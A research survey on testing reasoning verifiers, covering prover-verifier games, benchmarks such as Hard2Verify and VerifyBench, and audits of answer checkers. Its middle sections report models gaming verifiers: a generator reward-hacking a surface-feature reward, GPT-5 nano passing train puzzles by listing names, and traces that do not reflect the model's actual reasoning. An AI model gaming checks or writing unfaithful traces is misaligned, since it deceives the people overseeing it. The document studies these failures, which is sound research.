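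It is unclear whether the rewritten solutions are easier to check. Kim and Lee report that the solutions became shorter and more structured, but they didn't have people judge them. The sneaky translator needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, which hints that the verifier became more robust, though this is based on only two rounds. A translator that keeps the solver's answer can also write a new argument for it, which is enough for checking the answer but not for finding out how the solver reached it.

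### Letting the verifier ask questions

In the games so far, the verifier receives one argument and decides. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) compares this with protocols in which the verifier can ask questions or hear from two provers. The last column of the table gives the class of problems that ideal players could settle. Each class contains the ones above it.

| Protocol | Provers | Exchange | Class |
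|---|---|---|---|
| adp | One | One message to the verifier | NP |
| mac | One helpful, one not | One of them, chosen at random, points out a feature of the input | MA |
| debate | Two opponents | Several rounds | PSPACE |
| nip | One | Several rounds of questions and answers | PSPACE |
| mnip | Two that can't communicate | Several rounds, with cross-examination | NEXP |

The adp protocol is the game from Anil and colleagues. Nip and mnip are new, and both have a variant that trains the prover to reveal nothing beyond the answer. Hammond and Adam-Day show that the link between equilibria and sound protocols can fail in adp when the verifier is allowed to answer at random and make occasional errors. For nip, they prove a similar link that allows such errors, using losses that measure the worst case over all problems, not the average. But in their experiments they trained on a finite set of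 examples with ordinary methods, so the theorem doesn't cover the verifiers they obtained.

Their first task is graph isomorphism, which means deciding whether two graphs (sets of points joined by connections) are the same apart from the names of the points. The data contained 10,000 random graphs with about ten points each. The verifier was a small neural network with too few layers to distinguish all the pairs, so its accuracy without help had a known limit.

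With nip, the verifier learned to classify the pairs almost perfectly, while adp, debate and mnip brought no improvement. The verifier can classify a pair by picking a random point in one graph and asking the prover for the matching point in the other. If the prover can supply one, the graphs are probably the same. In adp, the verifier can't ask anything, and Hammond and Adam-Day think the second prover in debate and mnip makes the procedure harder to learn. The protocol with the greatest theoretical power did no better than the weakest. The prover helped most when the verifier was too small to solve the task alone but large enough to learn to ask these questions.

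The second task is to decide whether a Python program matches its description. Hammond and Adam-Day took two human-written solutions to each programming problem and had GPT-4o-mini insert a subtle bug into one of them. They kept a bug only if the program was still valid Python and failed at least one test. The median bug changed seven characters. They used GPT-4o as the prover and GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, and fine-tuned both for eight rounds on conversations in which the verifier had decided correctly.

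Every protocol beat a verifier trained alone, and nip and mnip improved accuracy the most, by around 11%. To measure worst-case performance, Hammond and Adam-Day tested the verifier on each program ten times and counted the programs it got wrong every time. Most protocols did much better than the lone verifier on this measure, and mnip did best. However, these tests used the prover that the verifier had trained with, so they show how persistent the verifier's errors are, not whether a new prover could fool it.

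Part of the advantage also came from the training method. The lone verifier rejected too many programs, and fine-tuning only on its correct decisions made this worse. When Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some of the verifier's guesses with the true label during training, the lone verifier's accuracy rose a lot, while the protocols' accuracy changed little on average. All the protocols then had fewer persistent errors, and debate did especially well. The ranking from the first experiment therefore does not reliably show which protocol is best.

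### A larger search against a fixed verifier

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) measures how selection alone exposes a verifier's weaknesses. The experiment uses short programs built from six instructions: add 1, subtract 1, double, triple, negate and square. Each task hides a program of four instructions. A candidate's true score is the share of eight inputs on which its output matches that of the hidden program. The learned verifier estimates this score for N candidates and picks the one with the highest estimate. The verifier's soundness is the average true score of its picks divided by that of an exact checker choosing from N candidates.

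| Candidates (N) | 1 | 16 | 128 | 512 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.13 |

The first figure doesn't reflect the verifier's ability, because with one candidate there is nothing to choose. Much of the later fall occurred because the exact checker's picks improved from 0.079 to 0.831 as the search grew. The learned verifier's picks also started at 0.079, peaked at around 512 candidates and ended at 0.104, though its own estimates kept rising throughout. With 2,048 candidates, choosing at random would have given a soundness of about 0.10, so the verifier was barely better than chance.

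This verifier is very artificial. It is a linear formula over counts of instructions and pairs of neighbouring instructions, fitted to 1,000 labeled programs per task, and it never runs the programs. For example, "add 1, add 1, double, add 1" turns x into 2x + 5, while "add 1, double, add 1, add 1" turns x into 2x + 4, so the two programs give different outputs on every input. But they contain the same instructions and the same neighbouring pairs, so the verifier must give them the same score. Its collapse shows how selection exploits errors that a verifier cannot detect, but not how quickly a capable model would fail as the verifier.

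Reddy M and Karmakar then repeated the test in a language with about ten billion possible programs and with stronger verifiers. They also had two Anthropic models judge Python solutions without running them, and used the programs' real tests as the exact checker.

| Verifier | Soundness, small search | Soundness, largest search | Largest N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear formula, larger language | 0.94 | 0.32 | 4,096 |
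| Decision trees, larger language | 0.94 | 0.59 | 4,096 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Python | 0.84 | 0.73 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Python | 0.86 | 0.82 | 32 |

In the larger language, the true score of the linear formula's picks leveled off, though the researchers had predicted it would collapse. The decision trees' picks kept improving up to 4,096 candidates, but more slowly than the exact checker's. Sonnet's drop was small enough to be chance. These Python figures leave out every problem on which all the sampled solutions scored the same, and 32 candidates is a small search, so they don't rule out a decline with more candidates.

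Deliberate deception misled the model judges less than selection from honest solutions did. When Reddy M and Karmakar asked a model to write subtly wrong code, most of its programs were right, so that attack barely tested the judges. But when Haiku judged 32 honest solutions to a problem, its score for the most overrated one was on average 0.53 above the true score.

The researchers also trained a generator against a fixed verifier, a linear formula over surface features of code. The generator, a small open model called Qwen2.5-1.5B, wrote Python programs for 400 steps of reinforcement learning, with the formula's output as the reward. The reward rose from 0.44 to 0.62, but the true score rose to 0.62 and then fell to 0.06 as the model settled on fragments about 17 tokens long. When the researchers updated the formula every 25 steps, using real test results for 10% of the recent programs,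 the final true score was 0.40, close to the 0.46 from rewarding real test results throughout. Each condition was run only once. The verifier used only surface features, so a stronger one might stay reliable for longer.

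## Audits of the tests: shortcuts, empty traces and faulty answer checkers

A generator trained against a weak verifier can drift toward whatever the verifier accepts. Similarly, a verifier can score well on a test without doing the checking the test was meant to measure. The traces it judges may not have contributed to the answers, and the program that labels the answers may accept wrong ones. Better problem generators remove some of these faults, but others would persist in realistic data.

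### Scoring well without checking

Trace length can unintentionally reveal the label. If each step has a 5% chance of being wrong, 77% of five-step traces have no errors, compared with 28% of 25-step traces. On an equal mix of the two, a verifier that accepts every short trace and rejects every long one is right 75% of the time.

Programs that insert errors also add cues that help a verifier find them. If the program usually corrupts an early step, a verifier can often locate the error by guessing an early step. A language model that rewrites the corrupted steps may word them oddly. An inserted number may also differ from a copy of the original elsewhere in the trace, and the small models in *The Validation Gap* relied on this mismatch. Bertolazzi and colleagues found that the models compare numbers in their middle layers, before the later layers have finished computing the sum, which probably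 explains this reliance. When the researchers added activations from layer 22 of Qwen-2.5-1.5B to layer 1, the model's accuracy on errors where the same wrong number appeared in both places rose by around 81 percentage points.

Test designers can remove these cues from synthetic data by corrupting a random step, recalculating the later steps and comparing correct and faulty traces of equal length. In realistic data, longer arguments contain more errors, so length will still predict the label.

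Some cues come from the task itself. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained BERT, an early, small language model, to judge whether a statement follows from a list of facts and if-then rules. They first set BERT's weights by hand so that it solved every such problem up to ten steps deep, which showed that the model was large enough for the task. They then trained it on problems from two generators. One draws the rules and facts first and computes which statements follow, while the other first assigns true or false to each statement and then draws rules that fit. Both can produce every problem in the set, but with different frequencies. The table gives accuracy in percent by number of reasoning steps.

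| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 3 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Truth first | 99.8 | 96.0 | 57.3 |
| Truth first | Truth first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.0 |
| Truth first | Rules first | 97.3 | 54.2 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.4 | 95.6 |
| Both | Truth first, slightly changed | 98.1 | 80.3 | 55.2 |

Guessing would score 50%, so a model that was almost perfect on the kind of problem it was trained on was close to chance on another kind. One cue it could use was the number of rules. Adding a rule can never make a provable statement unprovable, so problems with more rules tend to have more provable statements. Zhang, Li and colleagues rebalanced the data to remove this cue, but others remained, and they argue that removing all of them together is infeasible. BERT is far weaker than current models, but the cues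 are in the problems, so any model could learn them. Testing a model on problems from a second generator is an easy way to check whether it has.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, built several controls into their logic problems. Each problem gives a list of facts and rules and, by default, four candidate statements, of which exactly one follows. The program builds a separate proof for each candidate, then breaks three of the proofs by deleting a fact or rule or, in some versions, by adding or removing a "not". The controls are as follows:

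- Every property is a string of five random letters, as in "Alice is abcde", so knowledge of the world is no help. The program draws new strings and names for each problem.
- The program chooses the fact or rule to corrupt uniformly at random, so its position in the proof gives nothing away.
- The program shuffles the facts and the candidates.

A small cue still remains. In the simplest version, a proof 16 steps deep consists of one fact and 16 rules, and the program breaks it by deleting one of these 17 statements. One time in 17, it deletes the rule that leads to the candidate, and the candidate's property then appears nowhere in the facts. A model that rules out such candidates and guesses among the rest scores 26.6% instead of 25%. This cue is harmless and shrinks as proofs get longer, but it shows why designers should measure cues as well as try to prevent them.

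One way to measure shortcuts is to hide the problem and show the verifier only the trace. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) did this with trained verifiers on four sets of mathematics problems, and also paired solutions with the wrong problem. The table shows the average percentage of problems solved when the verifier picks the best of N solutions.

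| Generator and verifier | N | No verifier | Full input | Problem hidden | Wrong problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, Skywork 1.5B | 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, answer-trained Llama 8B | 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, step-trained Llama 8B | 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

With the problem hidden, the verifiers kept between 71% and 81% of their gain. Xu and colleagues conclude that such verifiers mainly score a solution on whether it is coherent, not on whether it answers the question. But a written solution usually repeats the numbers in the problem, so hiding the problem may remove little information. Showing the verifiers the wrong problem eliminated the whole gain for Llama's solutions. This should happen if a verifier uses the problem, because every solution is then wrong and the ranking carries no information. The verifiers' scores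 therefore seem to depend on whether a solution matches the problem, although the verifiers can do most of their ranking without seeing it.

Synthetic tasks allow a stricter version of this baseline. A program can keep a trace word for word and change one rule in the problem, so that a valid step becomes invalid. If half the test cases are originals and half are altered, a classifier that sees only the trace can't exceed 50% accuracy. Realistic problems rarely allow such a small change with a known effect on the label.

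### Traces that leave out the reasoning

Researchers often use step checks to learn how a generator reached its answer, which assumes that the generator used the steps it wrote. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on 40 tasks from REASONING GYM in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They trained models with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer. Their main results are for Qwen2.5-3B.

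Their first measure, the causal importance of reasoning (CIR), captures how much the answer depends on the trace. They cut the trace after each token k, make the model answer at once, and record the probability pₖ that it gives to its eventual answer. They compare this with p_T, the probability after the full trace of T tokens:

CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(pₖ, p_T).

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. With logarithms to base 2, its maximum is 1. If a model gives its answer a 10% chance for the first 80% of the trace and a 95% chance after that, its CIR is about 0.5. If the probability starts at 90% and ends at 95%, the CIR is below 0.01, because the answer was already very likely before the model wrote anything.

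The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), checks whether a reader could get the answer from the trace. The researchers delete the answer from the trace and ask GPT-4o-mini to predict it, once from the trace alone and once from the trace and the question. SR is 1 if the two predictions agree and 0 otherwise. The measure is lenient, since a trace can score 1 with steps missing, but a low average is a clear sign of vague traces.

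After training, CIR had fallen on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17. The final CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. The results show that answer rewards can't be relied on to improve the reasoning, but not that they usually make it empty, since neither measure fell on a majority of tasks. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

To test whether the traces helped, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues trained the same model to answer directly, with no trace. On tasks where the reasoning model ended with both measures below 0.15, it was on average 5.3 points less accurate than the direct model. On tasks where either measure was high, it was 18 points more accurate. This comparison is stronger evidence than the measures alone because it shows that the model could learn the first group of tasks just as well without a trace. On a matrix task, for example, the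 reasoning model's answers improved while its traces shrank to general plans that skipped the intermediate matrices.

A step verifier can judge every line of such a trace correctly and still reveal little about how the generator got its answer. An error in step 3 may not affect the answer because the model never used that step, and even if the verifier finds no errors, the model may have relied on a pattern that will fail on the next problem. A complete and valid proof supports its conclusion however the model reached it, but a vague trace doesn't.

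Wang and colleagues found much better traces after training on answer rewards alone. They took 1,768 correct answers to their logic problems, extracted about 89,000 statements from the reasoning, and used a theorem prover to check each against the given facts and rules. It confirmed 94.6% of them, and in 89.4% of the traces the earlier statements were enough to prove the final answer. The two studies may be compatible, because training raised accuracy from 34% to 90%, and this 56-point gain is in the range where Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues saw both measures improve. The model probably can't solve such problems without writing out the steps. The theorem prover also tested only whether the statements were true, not whether the model's answer depended on them.

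Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues also tried two remedies. For eight tasks with CIR and SR near zero, they had o3-mini write explanations as if for a student, and trained the model on these before reinforcement learning. Without the explanations, CIR ended at about 0.05, SR below 0.1 and accuracy at around 30%. With 64 explanations, CIR reached about 0.4 and SR about 0.65, and accuracy also rose. The second remedy, which needs no expert explanations, was to add CIR or SR to the reward. Raising one measure generally raised the other, and accuracy stayed about the same.

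A model could earn the SR reward by copying the question into its trace, so the researchers also scored the traces with such restatements removed, and the gains remained. Similarly, a model rewarded for CIR could raise it by leaving its answer open until the last few lines, so a high CIR is weaker evidence when the model was trained to produce it.

*When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) adds a warning for the verifier without changing the generator. Its method looks for signs that a model settled on its answer too early. If it finds them, it adds a sentence to the trace giving the estimated chance that the text is inconsistent with the model's internal decision process. A reward model then scores the trace, including the warning.

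Making a synthetic task harder can reduce this fault, because a model then has to write out the steps it can't do internally. But this works only until models improve, and the fault would remain in realistic data, where nobody knows in advance which problems a model can solve without its trace.

### Verdicts that do not follow from the check

A related problem is that when a verifier writes out its checks, its verdict may not depend on them. Patel (2026), in *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought*, observed this in models trained to solve cryptarithms. In these puzzles, symbols replace the digits and operators in a set of equations, and the solver has to find an assignment that makes all the equations true. Patel wrote a search program that answers about 71% of the puzzles, turned its steps into text, and trained a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model on them.

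The model learned to write lines that look like checks. In one line meant to find a digit whose product with 4 ends in 4, the model correctly writes that 6 × 4 ends in 4, but then concludes that "none matches" and rules out the correct operation. In an audit of 7,566 lines from 100 attempts, the arithmetic was right on 97% to 100% of the lines of each type, but the verdict followed from the line's numbers only 16% to 57% of the time. On the most common type of elimination line, the arithmetic was always right, but the verdict was right only 34.9% of the time.

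Patel attributes this to the training text. The search program writes "drop" only where dropping is correct, so a model can learn to write the phrase at that point in the line without learning the condition for dropping. Training error fell almost to zero, while accuracy on new puzzles stayed between 1% and 7% across eleven ways of writing the traces. In one of these, each verdict restated its evidence, but accuracy was no better.

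When Patel revealed which symbol stood for which digit, accuracy on the same puzzles rose from 3% to 57%, while revealing half of the symbols barely helped. The search was therefore the main obstacle. The title's general claim is broader than the evidence supports, because Patel trained small add-on modules instead of whole models, limited answers to 7,680 tokens, and tested two larger models on only 20 puzzles each. On another task, finding a rule for changing strings of bits, training on the model's own successful searches raised accuracy from 52.6% to 67.8%. The winner of the competition that supplied the puzzles avoided the search by having the model memorize a catalog of 4,205 entries and check the candidates it listed.

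These models were solving puzzles, but GPT-4's verdicts on Game of 24 sometimes had the same fault, and a verifier that learns from written checks could learn it too. A test that scores only verdicts can miss the fault when one verdict is usually right, and correct arithmetic above each verdict makes the verifier look careful. On synthetic tasks, a program can read each line and work out which verdict its numbers imply. This detects the fault but doesn't fix it, and there is usually no such program for checks written in free prose.

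### Answer checkers that accept the wrong solutions

The program that decides which answers are correct can also be faulty. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied puzzles in which a model sees descriptions of trains, each labeled eastbound or westbound, and has to infer a general rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The checker tests only whether the answer gives every train in the puzzle the right label, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains without inferring any rule.

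The researchers detect shortcuts by renaming the trains and cars while keeping their colours and other properties. A real rule still works on the renamed puzzle. An answer counts as a shortcut if it passed the original check but fails after renaming, because it depends on the old names. The table shows results for seven of the models.

| Model | Hard puzzles solved | Shortcuts, hard puzzles (of 250) | Shortcuts, all puzzles (of 1,000) |
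|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2% | 0 | 0 |

The original checker would have marked about 77% of GPT-5 nano's answers to the hard puzzles as correct, although the model had found a rule for only 3% of them. More than 90% of all shortcuts occurred on the harder half of the puzzles, which suggests that models use shortcuts when they can't find the rule.

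Helff and colleagues describe shortcuts as specific to models trained by reinforcement learning with automatic rewards, since no other model took any. The link is weaker than this suggests, because GPT-5 nano alone produced almost three quarters of the shortcuts, two OLMo-3 models trained with such rewards took none, and the researchers had to presume how OpenAI trained its models. Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on the puzzles, one with the original checker and one with a checker that renames the objects. With the original checker, the model's rewards under the two checks diverged after about 250 steps, and after 500 they differed by about 3.5 points out of a maximum of 10. With the renaming checker, the gap stayed close to zero. The experiment had only one run with each checker, on one type of puzzle, but the runs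 differed only in the checker.

Renaming catches only the answers that depend on names. An answer that listed each eastbound train's full set of colours and shapes would still pass, though it is no more general than a list of names. A better synthetic task could remove most of this fault by also generating new trains from the hidden rule and testing the answer on them. In realistic data, new test cases need correct labels, which often have to come from a person or a trusted solution. Some realistic data can still be renamed, such as variables in code or people in a word problem.

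Synthetic labels can also be wrong because of a bug in the program that assigns them. Wang and colleagues used the solver Z3 to recheck 1,000 problems from every configuration and found no errors, which makes an error rate above 0.3% unlikely for each configuration. But this kind of audit can't detect a badly chosen definition of "correct". The train checker had no bug, and its fault lay in the definition its designers chose. The dispute over whether a sorting step must carry the full list of words is also about what the label should mean. A synthetic task makes its definition explicit, so people can inspect and change it, whereas in realistic data the definition may exist only in the labelers' judgments.

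## Richer and more realistic task suites

Passing a synthetic Sudoku test, even one with no shortcuts or faulty labels, shows only that a verifier can check Sudoku. Researchers can enrich a test suite in two ways. They can add many more synthetic task families, so that a good score can't depend on the quirks of one puzzle. They can also use tasks closer to real reasoning, with natural errors, several valid routes to an answer, long solutions, and steps whose validity is debatable. Neither change guarantees the other, since a suite of 1,000 puzzles may contain no realistic tasks and a realistic suite may cover only olympiad mathematics.

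### Hundreds of task families

The number of tasks in a suite limits how precisely it can measure a verifier. On the five tasks in BIG-Bench Mistake, o3's scores range from 64.3% to 92.0%, with a standard deviation of about 11 points. If other tasks vary as much, an average over five tasks estimates o3's performance on tasks in general with a standard error of about 5 points, however many traces each task contains. With 50 tasks, the standard error would be about 1.6 points.

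Stojanovski and colleagues wrote the generators in Reasoning Gym by hand. The settings control a problem's difficulty, structure (such as the depth of a proof) and style (such as variable names and number formats). Changing the style should not change a verifier's verdict, so it is an easy way to test robustness. Dobler, Lehnerer and colleagues translated 94 of the tasks for *Multilingual Reasoning Gym*, which has problems in 14 languages. Changing the language gives another test of robustness.

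The 400 environments in *RLVE* are also handmade. Each difficulty level contains the easier ones as subproblems, so a model that can sort eleven numbers can also sort ten. During training, the top difficulty level rises whenever the model solves at least 90% of the problems at that level. A verifier test could similarly adjust difficulty to keep a generator's error rate near a chosen value, so that even a strong model would make plenty of natural errors.

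Writing task families by hand limits how many a team can produce. The *RLVE* team tried having language models write environments, but struggled to get unambiguous questions, reliable generators and robust checkers without human help. *RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) automated the writing and filtered the results heavily. Claude 3.5 Sonnet received about 100 keywords, such as "topological sort", and wrote eight environments for each. A model then reviewed the code and the questions, and the researchers dropped every environment in which a higher difficulty setting didn't lower the success rate. After filtering, 418 of the roughly 800 environments remained.

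Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling the Scaling Logic*, used AI agents to expand their collection, SSLogic, from 400 problem families to 953 by developing new families from existing ones. Several independently written programs solve each problem from its hidden data, and the majority answer becomes the label. Other agents then try to solve the problem from its text alone, and at least three in five must reach the same answer. In a sample of 100 attempts, the programs agreed 93 times, but only 55 families passed the second test. Even when the programs agree, they can be solving a different problem from the one in the text, or the problem can be too hard for the agents working from the text. Liu and colleagues note that the rejected families tend to be harder, so the filter favors problems that current models can already solve.

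These collections have improved solvers on tests outside the training tasks. Training on all 400 *RLVE* environments raised a small model's average on six benchmarks by 3.37 points, after the model had stopped improving on its original data. Continuing to train on the original data instead added only 0.49 points, with more than three times the compute. The table gives other results, in percent. AIME is an American mathematics competition.

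| Collection | Model | Test | Comparison | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym, mathematical tasks | Qwen2.5-3B | MATH | 48.5 | 58.2 |
| Reasoning Gym, mathematical tasks | Llama 3.2 3B | MATH | 45.1 | 46.2 |
| ReSyn | Qwen2.5-7B | BIG-Bench Hard | 65.9 | 75.2 |
| ReSyn | Qwen2.5-7B | AIME 2024 | 9.8 | 14.0 |
| SSLogic, evolved families | Qwen3-8B base | AIME 2025 | 11.0 (original families) | 14.0 |

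Some of these gains are weaker evidence of transfer than they appear. Llama's gain on MATH is only slightly larger than its standard error. ReSyn's keywords came partly from BIG-Bench Hard problems, so that benchmark wasn't entirely new to the model. On a harder successor to BIG-Bench Hard, ReSyn raised accuracy from 11.2% to 14.3%, but always giving each task's most common answer would score 13.1%. About half of SSLogic's gain disappeared when Liu and colleagues equalized the number of training tokens.

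Two experiments varied the number of task families. *RLVE* trained four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments, and each model did better on 50 unseen environments as the number of training environments grew. The other experiment, by He and colleagues, held the total at about 16,000 problems. Training on 400 families gave 75.2% on BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 69.9% for 100 families and 71.2% for 25. The lower score for 100 families than for 25 suggests that the choice of families matters too, or that these results vary by a few points from run to run.

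### From solver suites to verifier tests

None of these studies trained or tested a reasoning verifier on its task families, and their checkers check only the final answer. Turning such a collection into a verifier test requires adding reasoning traces from a range of generators and labeling each step.

The labels are the hard part, as one of ReSyn's own environments shows. The solver has to find the cheapest path from the top left to the bottom right of this grid, moving only right or down:

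| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 9 |
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 2 |

The path with the lowest sum runs down the left edge and along the bottom, for a total of 24. A generator that always moves to the neighbour with the lower number goes 2, 5, 1, 6, 2, 7, 2 and reports 25. ReSyn's checker correctly rejects this answer, but it's unclear which step is wrong, because every move is legal and every sum is right. The move from 5 to 1 is the first that rules out a total of 24, so one labeller might mark that move as the error. Another might accept all the moves as exploration and mark the final claim that 25 is the minimum, because the generator never checked other paths.

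A third generator might fill in the lowest total for reaching every cell, and its steps would need a different checker. The designer can require one format, which makes labeling easy but excludes sound reasoning in other forms. Alternatively, the designer can label only properties that a program can check exactly, such as whether a sum is correct or whether the best total is still reachable, and report these labels separately.

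### Expert labels on olympiad mathematics

For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) chose realism over quantity. They took 80 problems from recent mathematical olympiads, had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve them, and kept 200 solutions. Experts labeled all 1,860 steps in over 500 hours, an average of at least 16 minutes per step. More than three quarters of the solutions answer open-ended questions, so a verifier can't check them just by comparing final answers.

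Annotators label steps strictly, marking a step wrong if it relies on an earlier mistake or lacks sufficient justification. In one solution, Gemini showed that an equality holds at a single point and then treated it as holding everywhere. An annotator marked this as an error, but Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model, accepted it.

The scores below are the harmonic mean of the share of correct cases the verifier accepts and the share of faulty cases it catches. When the task is to find the first error, the verifier must name the exact step.

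| Verifier | Steps | Whole solutions | First error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| o3 | 75.3 | 82.6 | 57.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 |

Weak verifiers failed by accepting almost every step. Llama's published scores imply that it accepted about 98% of correct steps and caught only 10% of wrong ones. GPT-5's score for locating the first error rose from 69.7 to 75.7 when it judged every step and its first "no" counted as the answer. Longer reasoning also helped, but a majority vote over many short checks by gpt-oss-20b did not.

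Good results on easier mathematics didn't carry over to the harder benchmark. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, fell from 78.3 on *ProcessBench* to 37.3, and Llama fell from 58.0 to 2.5. But the problems were harder, the generators stronger, the questions more open-ended and the labels stricter, so the comparison can't show which change mattered most. The generators seem to have had some effect, since all three models that Pandit and colleagues tested as both generators and verifiers caught Claude's errors most easily. This fits the finding of Zhou and colleagues that weaker generators make mistakes that are easier to detect.

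Pandit and colleagues also suggest that verifying is easier than solving, because models judged a larger share of their own steps correctly than they had written correctly. This is a low bar, because a verifier that accepted every step without checking would have an accuracy equal to the share of steps written correctly.

There don't seem to be published scores on this benchmark for flagship models released in 2026, and the 2025 scores probably understate what current models can do. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) tested a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini. They ran it eight times and counted a step as wrong if any run flagged it. This caught about 90% of the wrong steps, though each extra run can also add false alarms. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) used the benchmark to test still smaller open models.

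### Two benchmarks named VerifyBench

Two teams published unrelated benchmarks called VerifyBench in 2025. In both, the verifier judges whether a model's response agrees with a reference answer. The benchmarks are realistic in their subjects and in the length or variety of their responses, but they mostly test answer matching, and neither has step labels.

*VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), from Peking University and Ant Group, contains 3,989 questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. QwQ-32B generated all the responses, which average more than 4,500 tokens. Experts judged 45% of them correct. The best verifier, Qwen3-14B, was right 91.1% of the time overall, 97.0% in physics and 85.4% in mathematics.

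Verifiers that did well in one subject often did poorly in another. xVerify-8B, a model trained to compare answers, accepted 96.5% of correct answers in chemistry but only 55.8% in mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B scored 86.7% in physics but 54.6% in biology, where rejecting every answer would have scored about the same. The biology results are less certain than those for other subjects because the printed scores fit a set of only 249 questions, while the paper describes about 1,000 per subject. One model generated all the responses, so the benchmark doesn't test how the verifiers handle responses from other models.

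*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), from Zhejiang University and Meituan, used 22 generators. Its main set has 1,000 questions in general, logical and mathematical reasoning, each with one correct and one incorrect response. The best verifier, Qwen3-32B, scored 95.8% with reference answers and 78.9% without them, so a high score on this benchmark is weak evidence that a verifier can check a solution when the correct answer is unknown. The benchmark also excludes proofs.

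Yan and colleagues built a harder set from 1,000 responses on which five strong verifiers had split three to two. The best score on this set was 72.6%, but 70.9% of the responses are wrong, so rejecting everything would score almost as high. The selection also lowers the scores of the five verifiers used to select the cases, since at most three of them were right on any case and their average at the time of selection couldn't exceed 60%.

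### Whether synthetic scores predict realistic ones

No published study appears to run the same verifiers on synthetic and realistic tests and correlate the scores. Three models, or close versions of them, appear both in the retest of BIG-Bench Mistake by von Recum and colleagues and in Hard2Verify. o3 led gpt-oss-120b by 15 points on brackets and 14 on word sorting, but trailed it by 3 points at finding first errors in olympiad solutions. Qwen3-30B-A3B was behind o3 on all three tasks. Three models are too few to support a general conclusion, but a large lead on puzzles doesn't have to carry over to realistic tests.

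The closest published figure is for solvers, not verifiers. *Generalizable LLM Learning of Graph Synthetic Data with Post-training Alignment* (2025) trained models on synthetic graph problems and found a correlation of −0.34 between their scores on those problems and on realistic tasks. The correlation is across models trained in different ways, so it may mostly reflect overfitting to the synthetic problems. It doesn't show that a verifier's accuracy on mathematics falls as its accuracy on puzzles rises.

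There is somewhat better evidence that scores on realistic benchmarks matter in practice. *PRIME* (2026), a test of verifiers in mathematics and engineering, reports that a verifier's accuracy explained 92% to 94% of the variation in the performance of models trained with it. Yan and colleagues found that filtering training data with a verifier that scored 92.0% on their benchmark produced better models than filtering with one that scored 73.1%.

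The missing study would be fairly easy to run, because Pandit and colleagues have already tested 29 verifiers and someone could test the same ones on a synthetic suite. If the correlation between the two sets of scores were 0.6, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.3 to 0.8. With only ten verifiers, the interval would include zero. The study should also compare models of similar general ability, because a mix of very weak and very strong models would produce a high correlation on almost any pair of tests.

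### Machine-checked proofs

Formal proofs are a middle option between puzzles and expert-labeled mathematics. In a language such as Lean, each symbol and rule has one exact meaning, and a program checks whether every step follows. The reasoning can be as deep as in any mathematics paper, but labeling the steps takes little effort once the proof is formalized. Kamoi and colleagues used such labels to train verifiers, and the labels would also work for testing them.

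If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows, but a step that Lean rejects may still be true and only lack a detail that Lean needs. A test that treats every rejected step as wrong would penalize a verifier for accepting sound reasoning. To label a step as false, the designer also needs a counterexample or a formal proof that the step doesn't follow.

A proof that Lean accepts may still prove the wrong statement. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0 is a theorem. If a formalizer uses natural numbers where the original problem meant integers, the resulting statement can be provable even though the problem's author would call it false. Lean can't detect this because it checks the proof only against the formal statement.

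Current models still have trouble writing formal statements that match what was intended. *VeriContest* (2026) tests this on competitive programming problems. On a smaller version of the benchmark, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 97% of the problems but a correct formal specification for only 57%. It completed the specification, the code and a proof for 6.3%. Specifying a program differs from translating a theorem, but both depend on capturing the meaning of ordinary language.

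Formal libraries also lack much of modern mathematics, and experts can take months or years to formalize research, as Barkallah and colleagues point out.

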